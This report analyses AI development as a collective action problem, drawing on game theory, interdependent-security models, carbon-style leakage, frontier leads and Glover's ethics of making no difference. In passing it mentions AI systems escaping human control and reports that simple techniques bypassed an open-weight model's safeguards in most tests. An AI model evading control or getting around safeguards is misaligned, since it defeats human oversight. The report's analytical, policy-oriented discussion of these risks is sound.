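# Personal Precautions and the Collective Action Problem in AI Development

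## What makes a personal precaution work, and when does it depend on other people?

A personal precaution is something a person does to lower a risk to themselves, such as fastening a seat belt or declining to board an aircraft with a suspect engine. Arguments for caution about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often appeal to precautions like these. Some researchers and developers fear that very capable AI systems could escape human control or help their users do enormous harm. They argue that we should take precautions against these risks because a sensible person who met such a danger in private life would slow down or stay at home. This report calls that argument the personal-prudence analogy.

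The difficulty is that many companies and governments together decide which AI systems the world builds, whereas a passenger decides alone whether to board. Philosophers call this kind of situation a collective action problem when everyone in a group would benefit from some action but each member would benefit from not taking part. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has described AI risk in those terms.

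A seat belt works as a personal precaution for three reasons. The person who decides whether to wear it is the person it protects. It lowers that person's risk at once, whether or not anyone else on the road wears one. And other drivers do not drive more dangerously in response, so the wearer keeps the safety gained. Declining a flight goes further, because it cuts the passenger's risk from that flight to zero, even if everyone else boards.

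A personal precaution works without other people's cooperation when the person taking it bears the risk, their action removes all or much of that risk, and nobody else's response restores it. They then only have to weigh the precaution's drawbacks against the risk it removes. If any of these conditions fails, they also have to predict what other people will do.

### Who is "we"?

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay for the New York Times, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) ask readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent. They then describe technology companies in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane". Readers can refuse to board the plane in the question, but the race puts them on board whatever they decide, with competing firms at the controls.

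In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) imagines a world in which airliners crash every day and concludes, "You wouldn't fly. Nobody would." Refusing to fly would protect each person who did it, and if everyone refused, airlines would stop flying. Refusing to use AI doesn't give the same protection, because someone who never opens a chatbot would suffer from an AI catastrophe like everybody else.

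In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of a non-profit safety laboratory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares AI development to driving one's family up a new mountain road in thick fog, with steep drops on either side and no guardrails. In the same passage, he blames competition between companies and countries for the speed. But a driver alone on a foggy road can brake, so the analogy doesn't capture this competition. To capture it, the car would need several accelerators, each controlled by a different person.

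Writers who favour building the technology also reason from personal prudence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who will die without a dangerous operation. The operation represents superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the disease represents ageing and illness. His simplest calculation gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, provided that the launch goes well. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once lengthens the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true of any x below about 97%. The inputs are open to dispute, but the calculation also assumes one patient, one operation and one decision to operate. Bostrom concedes late in the paper that the analysis proceeds "as if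 the world had a knob for different dates", when in fact nobody has full control and different actors want different things. He also finds that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do, so humanity does not have the single set of interests that a patient has.

"We should take precautions" can therefore mean two things. "We" can be humanity as a whole, imagined as a single agent that could decide to slow down and then do it. Such an agent would meet all three conditions almost by definition, because it bears the risk, it can remove the risk by stopping, and nobody outside it could resume development. "We" can also be a single developer considering unilateral restraint, meaning one company or country slowing, pausing or forgoing AI development whatever the others do. That developer also bears the risk, but its restraint removes only the chance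 that its own systems cause a catastrophe. The total risk, the chance of a catastrophe from anyone's AI, may fall by much less, and rivals may respond in ways that raise it again. The analogy is most persuasive when "we" means humanity, and using it to advise one developer requires a further argument.

Philosophers have examined the step from "we ought" to "I ought". Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, argues that popular and academic writers make a mistake when they attribute obligations to uncoordinated groups of people. An obligation needs something that can act on it, and a group with no means of deciding cannot act. Worse, the mistake leaves the individual without guidance on what to do about a good she can bring about only with others. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, discusses a related proposal from Stephanie Collins's book *Group Duties* (2019).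 Collins holds that a group can bear a duty only if it has a procedure for making decisions as a group. Where it has none, she would translate a claim about what the group should do into "coordination duties" for each member.

One objection to this line of thought is that several people can try to do something together, each by trying to do their own part, without any procedure governing them. Even if one accepts the objection, Collins's translation seems useful for AI. In her translation, "we should slow down" means that a company or a government should work towards an arrangement under which all of them slow down. Whether the company should stop in the meantime, while the others carry on, is a separate question that depends on how its choice and theirs affect each other.

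### Hockey helmets and two kinds of trap

Economists call the effect of one party's choice on somebody else an externality. Wearing a seat belt has almost none. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling studied either-or choices that do have externalities. His first example is from ice hockey, shortly after an opponent's stick left Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins with a brain injury. Newsweek had reported that players would still not adopt helmets by individual choice. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. "It's foolish not to wear a helmet," one player said, but he went without because the other players did. He added that if the league made them wear helmets, they all would and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear one from then on whatever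 anybody said, but Schelling notes that he did not, as viewers of the local television channel knew.

Players' votes support what the anonymous man said. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that players skated without helmets when the choice was theirs, but in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets.

Like a seat belt, a helmet helps protect the player who wears it, whatever the others wear. But wearing one may also lose him a goal or his place in the team, and the size of that loss depends on whether the other players wear helmets. If everyone wears one, nobody is at a disadvantage. A league in which nobody wears a helmet is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, even though nearly every player would vote to change it. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* chapter makes the same point about AI developers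 and nations, which can each act rationally in their own interest and collectively produce a result that none of them wants.

Players can be stuck in this way for two reasons, each of which has a name in game theory. If playing without a helmet gives a player an edge whatever his opponents wear, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here, cooperating means wearing a helmet. The table ranks the outcomes for two players from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the row player's rank first.

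| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If your opponent wears a helmet, you get 4 by going without one (defecting) and 3 by wearing one (cooperating). If he goes without, you get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better for you either way, and the same is true for him, so you both defect and get 2 each when you could have had 3. In Schelling's description of a prisoner's dilemma, the choice that benefits one player harms the other by a larger amount.

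Suppose instead that a player would gladly wear a helmet if everyone else did, and only minds being the only one. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each party prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to cooperate, and otherwise prefers to defect. The name comes from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
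|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference between the two tables is that the 3s and 4s are swapped, but the stag hunt has two equilibria. If both players cooperate, neither wants to defect, because that would lower their payoff from 4 to 3. If both defect, neither wants to be the only one to cooperate, because that would lower their payoff from 2 to 1. People can stay in the worse equilibrium for years, each waiting for the others to cooperate first.

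The player quoted in Newsweek could have been in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because his remark doesn't show whether he would have taken his helmet off for an advantage once all the others had theirs on. The difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to help him. Schelling distinguishes improvements that hold by themselves once people reach them from improvements that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everybody else's. In a stag hunt, it can be enough for all the players to expect the others to switch, and talking may achieve that. In a prisoner's dilemma, players can talk and sincerely agree, but each will still do better by breaking the agreement.

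A league rule with penalties works in both games, and it can also change how people see a player who wears a helmet. Schelling observes that spectators may take a voluntary helmet as a sign of cowardice, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires.

What the players can see also matters in both games. Schelling notes that a person may want to carry a weapon if everybody else does but prefer to go unarmed if the rest are unarmed, and he asks in passing whether the same holds for nations and nuclear weapons. People can tell whether the others are armed when weapons are visible, but not when they are hidden. Schelling suggests that reliable weapons checks could help even where an outright ban is impossible.

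### Free riders

When many parties must cooperate, each may also be tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from the protection others provide without contributing to it. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, uses the example of a city subway. Everyone benefits if the city has one, but each resident saves money by not paying, since the trains will run as long as most other people pay. He applies this to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. If some companies paused, the others would have a financial interest in continuing and would still share in whatever safety the pause produced. He argues that countries that regulate AI would face the same problem with countries that do not.

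The subway comparison may understate the difficulty, because the trains still run for paying riders when someone dodges the fare. A company that keeps training ever more powerful models while its rivals pause contributes nothing to the common protection and may also recreate the danger the pause was meant to hold off.

How much free-riding a group can tolerate depends on the good in question. Schelling measures this by the smallest number of cooperators who would be better off cooperating even if everyone else defected. For a lighthouse, that number may be modest. Once enough shipowners share the cost, each contributor gains more than it pays, however many others use the light for free. In whaling, if enough vessels hunt without limit, no group of restrained whalers gains from its own restraint, whatever its size, because the others take the whales it leaves. A proposal for a partial pause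 in AI therefore depends on the empirical question of whether its safety benefits would remain if other developers continued, as with the lighthouse, or whether those developers would cancel them out, as in whaling.

Vaccination is an ordinary health precaution that allows free-riding. Schelling imagines the public health service announcing that, because the vaccine itself carries some risk, the country would do best with two-thirds of its people vaccinated, and that once two-thirds are vaccinated, it is better not to get the vaccine. Parents must then choose for their own children. The vaccine protects the child who receives it, as a seat belt would, but whether the child needs it depends on how many other parents have vaccinated theirs.

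### Heavier cars

Buying a big car protects the buyer, because the occupants of the heavier vehicle tend to do better in a collision, but it endangers people in other vehicles. In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%, holding the weight of the person's own car fixed. According to NBER's summary, *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, the data cover 4.8 million collisions that drivers reported to the police in eight American states. About 0.19% of these collisions involved a death, so an increase of that size would raise the figure to somewhat under 0.3%. The risk in any single crash is small, but Anderson and Auffhammer put the national accident cost that vehicle weight imposes on other people at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents on each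 gallon of petrol.

An extra 1,000 pounds is equivalent to the weight the Honda Civic has gained since 1981, according to Access Magazine's plain-language account of the research. The same account reports that a heavier vehicle protects its driver roughly as much as it harms others. On that estimate, the extra weight mostly shifts risk from one car to the other and removes little of it.

So the buyer bears only part of the risk that the purchase affects. The buyer's gain can also shrink, because other drivers can reason in the same way, and as they trade up, the first buyer is more and more likely to meet a vehicle as heavy as their own. By 2008 the average car on American roads was about 530 pounds heavier than its counterpart twenty years before. If everyone adds the same weight, most of the advantage in collisions between cars cancels out, but each owner has still paid for the extra steel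 and fuel. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma in which choosing the heavy car is defecting, and it fits Anderson and Auffhammer's remark that simple theory predicts an inefficiently heavy fleet without regulation.

### One airline's baggage checks

A heavy car protects its owner, but some precautions leave the person who takes them exposed to what others have failed to do. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) modelled this problem in *Interdependent Security*. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen checked luggage. Screening stops a bomb checked in at the airline's own desks, but not one in a bag transferred from another airline, because there is no time to examine transferred bags before departure. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bag that held it had entered the system in Malta and travelled through Frankfurt to London,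 and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted in its summary of the problem that an airline with infallible screening would still be at risk.

The numerical example that Kunreuther and Heal give has two identical airlines. An explosion costs the airline that suffers it 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of a bomb from its own check-in desks, and an unprotected neighbour adds a 10% chance of a bomb by transfer. Screening costs 185 and eliminates the risk from the airline's own desks entirely. (The probabilities are absurdly high for real flights, which keeps the arithmetic readable.) These are the expected costs to one airline:

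| Expected cost to one airline | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Protects** | 185 | 285 |
| **Does not protect** | 200 | 280 |

If both airlines screen, each pays 185 and faces no further risk. If only one screens, it pays 185 and still has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb transferred from the other airline, for an expected cost of 285. The other airline pays nothing for screening and faces only its own 20% chance of losing 1,000, an expected cost of 200. If neither screens, each has an expected cost of 280: 200 from bombs let through at its own desks and 80 from transferred bombs. A plane can be destroyed only once, so the model counts the 10% transfer risk only in the 80% of cases where the airline's own desks have not already let a bomb through.

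If both airlines protect, one that dropped its screening would see its cost rise from 185 to 200, so neither wants to change, and "all protect" is an equilibrium. "None protect" is also an equilibrium, because an airline that took up screening alone would see its cost rise from 280 to 285. Each airline's cost is 95 lower when both protect, but they can still be stuck in the equilibrium where neither does. The four outcomes rank in the same order as in the stag hunt table, and Kunreuther and Heal contrast their problem with the prisoner's dilemma for this reason.

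The same screening equipment can be worth buying if the other airline screens and a waste of money if it doesn't. Screening saves an airline the full 200 when the other airline is protected, but only 180 when it isn't, because the expected loss falls from 280 to 100. The difference of 20 comes from the 2% of cases in which both bombs would have come and stopping one would not save the plane. Any price between 180 and 200 therefore produces two equilibria. Below 180 each airline would screen whatever the other did, and above 200 neither would.

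When only one airline screens, its neighbour's expected cost falls from 280 to 200, and the two airlines' combined cost falls from 560 to 485. The airline that screens ends up 5 worse off than if neither had. With these numbers, the bad equilibrium is fragile. Paying one airline a little more than 5 would make screening worthwhile for it even alone, and the other would then screen without being paid, because its expected cost would be 185 with screening and 200 without.

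Larger groups can be much harder to persuade to take precautions, depending on how the danger spreads. In the airline model, each dangerous bag goes to only one other carrier, so adding carriers hardly changes the calculation. With very many carriers, being the only one to screen would be worth about 181 instead of 180. A computer virus or a fire in an apartment block, by contrast, can spread from one source to every neighbour. If ten unprotected neighbours each had an independent 10% chance of passing on a disaster, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 65%, and a precaution worth 200 to someone living alone would be worth about 70. Kunreuther and Heal find that in such settings the incentive to protect oneself approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. An airline has more reason to screen when others already do, whereas a person has less need of a vaccine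 when more people have had it.

A party can sometimes reduce this dependence by paying for extra precautions of its own. The Israeli airline El Al, as the paper notes, screened bags transferred from other carriers when no other airline did, so its safety depended much less on how carefully those carriers had screened them.

The model also holds the two probabilities fixed, but Kunreuther and Heal acknowledge that with terrorism, security measures may change them. A bomber who learns that one airline has installed scanners can check the bag in with another. Part of the risk that the first airline paid to remove would then move to the second, and some of it could return to the first in transferred luggage.

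## When does one developer's restraint lower the total risk?

An AI company that stops building powerful systems while its competitors carry on is in much the same position as the airline that buys scanners alone. How much safer everyone becomes depends on how much risk the other companies create and how they respond.

### Adding up separate risks

Suppose that several developers are at work, and that developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that these risks are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if every developer avoids a catastrophe. The chance of that is the product of the separate chances, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on, and the total risk R is what remains:

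R = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol Π means "multiply these together for every developer". The table applies the formula to four developers. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

| | Risk from each active developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| All four carry on | 5% | 18.5% |
| One stops and the others do not react | 5% | 14.3% |
| One stops and the others take a fifth more risk | 6% | 16.9% |
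| One stops and the others take a third more risk | 6.6% | 18.5% |

If the others do not react, the pause lowers the total risk by 4.3 percentage points. This is slightly less than the developer's own 5% because, in some of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, another developer would have caused one anyway. This overlap grows as the rivals take more risk. If each of the three rivals carried a 30% risk, the pause would lower the total only from 67.4% to 65.7%.

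Leakage is the share of the risk reduction from one developer's restraint that is lost because rivals do more or take less care. If the risk from each of the three rivals rises from 5% to 6%, 2.7 of the 4.3 percentage points come back, so leakage is about 62%. At 6.6% it reaches 100%, and any further increase would make the total risk higher than if the developer had never stopped. Rivals might take more risk because they gain the customers and engineers that the first company gives up, or because they cut their testing short when they see a chance to take the lead. They might also read the pause as a warning and become more careful, which would make leakage negative.

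The word "leakage" comes from climate economics. When one country taxes carbon emissions, its steelmakers may lose sales to competitors in countries without the tax. The taxing country also buys less coal and oil, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions abroad "carbon leakage" and measure it as a share of the cut at home.

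The danger from an AI system depends partly on who builds it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. This makes leakage a bigger worry for careful developers. Suppose a developer with a 2% risk competes with three that carry 6% each. If it stops, the total risk falls from 18.6% to 16.9%, but the gain is lost if each rival's risk rises from 6% to a little over 6.6%. That is an increase of about a tenth, compared with a third when all four were equally careful.

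Independence is also a strong assumption. If all four developers rely on the same safety technique, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the total risk is 5% whether four developers proceed or three. One developer's pause then doesn't lower the total risk, even if the others don't react to it. Real developers probably fall in between, since they use similar methods but don't make all the same mistakes.

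### Chains and prizes

The formula suits a danger that any developer could trigger alone, but the efforts of several parties can combine in other ways. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) studied how individual contributions combine to produce a public good, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available to the group was the sum of what its members provided. Published safety research roughly fits that assumption, because a company that moves staff from building models to studying their safety adds to shared knowledge whatever other companies do.

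Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. AI safety comes close to this if one developer is far more careless than the rest. If one developer poses a 40% risk and three others pose 2% each, the total risk is 43.5%. It falls to 42.4% if one of the careful three stops, and to 5.9% if the careless one stops. But the developers most likely to volunteer to stop are the careful ones, whose restraint lowers the total risk least.

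Under the best-shot rule, the group gets as much as its largest contributor provides. Hirshleifer associated this rule with a single prize of overwhelming importance that any member's effort might win. A reliable method for controlling very capable AI could be such a prize, if everyone could copy it once someone found it. A pause by the developer most likely to find the method would then be harmful if it interrupted the search, but valuable if the developer put its best people on the search.

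The rules also affect how much people leave to others. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short of what the group needs by the least under the weakest-link rule, by more under the sum rule, and by the most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who chose in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. Under the weakest-link rule, somebody who neglects their part brings the whole group down to that level, themselves included, and nobody else can make up for it. Each person can wait for somebody else to succeed under the best-shot rule, because one success is enough for everyone.

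The encouraging result for weakest-link cases assumes that every developer wants AI development to be safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that a developer who thinks the risks from AI aren't real may rush ahead regardless of what others do. In a weakest-link case, one such developer is enough to set the level of safety for everyone.

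### When the danger follows the frontier

Much of the concern about AI focuses on the frontier, the most capable systems that exist at a given time and the companies that build them. If the danger depends only on how capable the best system is, one developer's restraint lowers the total risk only when it holds the frontier back.

Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B and nine months ahead of developer C. If C pauses, the frontier advances as before. If A pauses for a year, the frontier stands still for four months, until B catches up, and then advances at B's pace. This delays all later progress by four months and leaves A eight months behind B when it resumes work. A leader's pause can delay the frontier by at most the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If A and B both paused for the year, the delay would be nine months.

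Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its head start to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. He calls it "dropping out of the race" when a developer slows or stops even though others will overtake it. A developer can do either without anyone else's agreement. Such restraint also avoids one of his main worries about collective arrangements, that too few people could end up with the power to enforce them. But he thinks it can easily be inadequate. A developer burning a lead can slow down only until the lead runs out, and if it drops out, the developers still in the race go on creating the risk it wanted to avoid.

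The best evidence on the length of developers' leads compares closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored leading open-weight models on a common scale and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures change from week to week. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights a month earlier. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

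Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the average lag of open-weight models was about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the strongest open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

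These numbers measure how long the leading closed developers could hold back *together* before an open-weight model caught up. A single company has far less time, because its nearest rival is usually another closed developer. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had come closer to them than any Google model since February. On that measure, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a lead, and if either had stopped, the other would have kept the frontier where it was. Anthropic's six-week delay would fit within a 93-day lead, but a company tied for first has no lead to use.

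A very large lead in computing power would last longer, though not indefinitely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, as researchers find better methods. If a leader made no progress while that trend continued, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause that also reduced research on AI capabilities, but AI systems that do such research could speed it up.

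Anthropic's handling of one model shows what defenders can do with a few months' head start. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, had comparable abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

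Anthropic had restricted who could use a finished model, which is a milder step than not building it, and Fasano and colleagues are judging both their employer's policy and a competitor's product. Still, Anthropic seems to have used its lead well. In June 2026, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models were catching up so fast that it hardly mattered whether Anthropic restricted its own. That seems right if the aim was to keep such abilities away from attackers for good, but the restriction did let defenders go first for as long as the lead lasted.

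### What the extra time is for

A delay of a few months can lower the total risk or only postpone it, depending on the kind of risk. Some risks accrue over time. For example, if criminals can use a powerful AI system to attack power grids, each year the system exists adds to the chance of a disaster. If the added risk is 1% a year, building the system two years later lowers the total risk up to any given date by about two percentage points, even if nobody does anything useful in the meantime.

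Other risks arise once, at a transition. The usual example is when people first build an AI system far more capable than themselves and find out whether they can control it. If their method of control has a 20% chance of failing this year, it will have the same chance in two years unless somebody improves it. A delay reduces this kind of risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

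Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers in the meantime. If r is the risk at the transition and b is the yearly risk of dying from something else first, the chance of surviving both after a year's wait is (1 − b)(1 − r). Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers r by more than about b × (1 − r).

Carlsmith puts an individual's yearly risk of death (b) at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. For civilisation, he uses a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If the risk at the transition is 20%, an individual gains from waiting when safety work lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points a year, while civilisation gains when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.08 points a year. The calculation assumes that a successful transition would remove the background dangers, so it may overstate the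 downside of waiting. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily lower the risk fast enough to justify waiting for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

Bostrom compared humanity to a heart patient facing a dangerous operation and used a yearly death risk of 2.5%. At that rate, safety work would have to cut the risk from AI by about two percentage points a year to justify the wait. Carlsmith considers Bostrom's figure too high, but he agrees that what matters is how fast the risk falls. He criticises advocates of restraint who would keep a pause in place when the remaining risk is 1% or less, without asking how much safer each extra year makes the world.

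All of this treats humanity as a single decision-maker that waits, learns and then proceeds. When one developer holds back alone, it also matters who uses the time and who then makes the transition. A company that uses up its lead can do safety research in that time and apply it to its own next system. If the company drops out instead, another developer builds the next system. Carlsmith notes that the company can still do safety research, probably with a larger share of its resources, but the research reduces the risk at the transition only if the remaining developers adopt it.

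He also gives an example in which dropping out makes things worse. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its competitor does, and a 10% chance in the long run if neither rushes. If the competitor is going to rush anyway, the country raises the total risk from 50% to 60% by stepping aside, which amounts to leakage of 120%. If the competitor is holding back, the country keeps the risk at 10% by doing the same. These probabilities are also invented, and the result depends heavily on the country's belief that it would be the safer of the two. If it would in fact be more dangerous, stepping aside lowers the risk.

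### "If we don't, someone else will"

A developer with doubts about its work can argue that stopping would be pointless because somebody else would build the same thing. This argument is strongest if the replacement would arrive almost as soon and be no safer. Other companies have matched most public advances within months, which supports the prediction that somebody else would build it. But those companies were following a leader that kept advancing, and they might be slower without one.

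One reason is that followers can learn from a leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is cheaper than discovering everything independently. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that after Anthropic and other American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese companies released only fast, cheap versions of their models from late July 2026. American companies meanwhile launched one flagship after another. Some observers concluded that Chinese developers had lost the method they had relied on to advance.

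Then, on 24 October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which one index ranked fourth in the world. 佘 saw this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot had already credited its previous model, Kimi K3, to original design changes. The episode is weak evidence either way, because a two-month lull could reflect ordinary release schedules and a company has an incentive to describe its progress as its own. It does suggest that Moonshot could keep improving when copying became harder, but a leading developer's complete withdrawal would be a much harder test.

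Leading companies may also help their rivals raise money. The Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that only real revenue from AI brings in more investment. If so, a company that turns a new capability into a successful product encourages investors to fund anyone who might copy it. Declining to build the product avoids this. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, lists a general fall in funding among the ways AI progress could slow. However, nobody knows how much of the industry's funding depends on any one company, and if several companies have products of similar quality, the others' products can give investors the same encouragement.

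However, a company that stops cannot take its resources out of the industry. Its customers can buy elsewhere, often without losing much. SemiAnalysis, a technology analysis firm, found that at its release in December 2024, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 scored within about a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a 100-point composite of four tests. Interconnects predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work. When customers leave, revenue that would have funded the first company's research funds a rival's instead. Engineers who joined to work on the most capable systems may also move to rivals, taking their knowledge with them.

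Restraint can also hinder safety research. A company that no longer builds frontier models can keep studying older ones and publish what it finds, but some problems may appear only in more capable systems. Carlsmith thinks restraint should mainly make room for research on actual AI systems. If the companies that care most about safety are the first to stop building frontier models, they may be unable to study the systems that most need studying unless a rival gives them access.

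The replaceability argument is hard to answer for a company whose nearest competitor is equally capable and careful. If that company withdrew, the industry might slow a little because there would be less to copy and investors would be less excited, but frontier development would continue almost as fast. The argument is weaker for a company several months ahead of everyone else, because those months are useful if someone spends them on safety. It fails for a company more reckless than its likely replacement, since the world would be safer if the replacement took over.

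### Does making no difference excuse taking part?

Some people would object to this accounting and say that nobody should help build something dangerous merely because others would build it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses.

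Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts that the excuse would succeed if the choice really made no difference. But he argues that it usually makes more difference than it seems to. The scientist could do something useful instead, while the person who replaces him might otherwise have done nothing useful. Taking the job may also improve his colleagues' opinion of weapons research. Refusing on principle may discredit it a little, and would let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. An AI company that withdraws could similarly affect what researchers consider respectable and how seriously governments take its warnings.

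Small effects can also build on each other in what Glover calls spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. One company leaving the race might likewise make it easier for the next to leave, though Glover warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

Glover adds that when many people cause a harm together, each is responsible for a share of it, even if no one would notice that person's contribution. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth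 of the total harm. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes for an ethics course, points out that this share is still one lunch.

The principle applies to harms that increase by degrees, such as the pressure to hurry that each additional competitor adds, but not to harms with a sharp threshold. Glover's example of a threshold is an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. An AI developer that never reaches the frontier may also make no difference, unless its attempt to catch up makes the leaders go faster.

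Glover also considers the question "what if everyone did that?" A developer can use it to judge whether a joint pause is desirable, and everyone would be safer if all developers stopped, but the developer still has to find out what its own pause would do. Similarly, a country that disarms because it would be good if all countries did so may be destroyed if it is the only one.

The strongest case against taking part is that a person's own role in causing a bad result matters, as well as how bad the result is. Glover names this idea after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person refuses to take part in a lie, even if the lie goes on to rule the world. Carlsmith lists a similar possible reason for dropping out of the AI race: a company may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it.

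Glover rejects this principle, and he makes the strongest objection to it, which is that other people may suffer when someone refuses to do wrong. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. If the visitor refuses, he has killed nobody, but all twenty die. Glover can admire the character of a person who cannot bring himself to shoot, but he thinks we should not confuse this admiration with approval of the choice. By the same reasoning, a careful AI company that withdraws and leaves the frontier to a careless one may keep its conscience clear but make everyone else less safe.

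The visitor, however, knows how many people he would save. An AI company that stays in the race for the sake of safety has only its own estimate that it is more careful than the company that would replace it. Its competitors may have made the same estimate about themselves, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

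## Why would developers race toward a disaster they would share?

A developer that caused a catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else, but fear of that may not be enough to make it careful. Two models explain why. In one, each team gives up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. In the other, a developer expects that if it holds back, a rival will run the same risk, so the prospect of disaster gives it no reason to wait.

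### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

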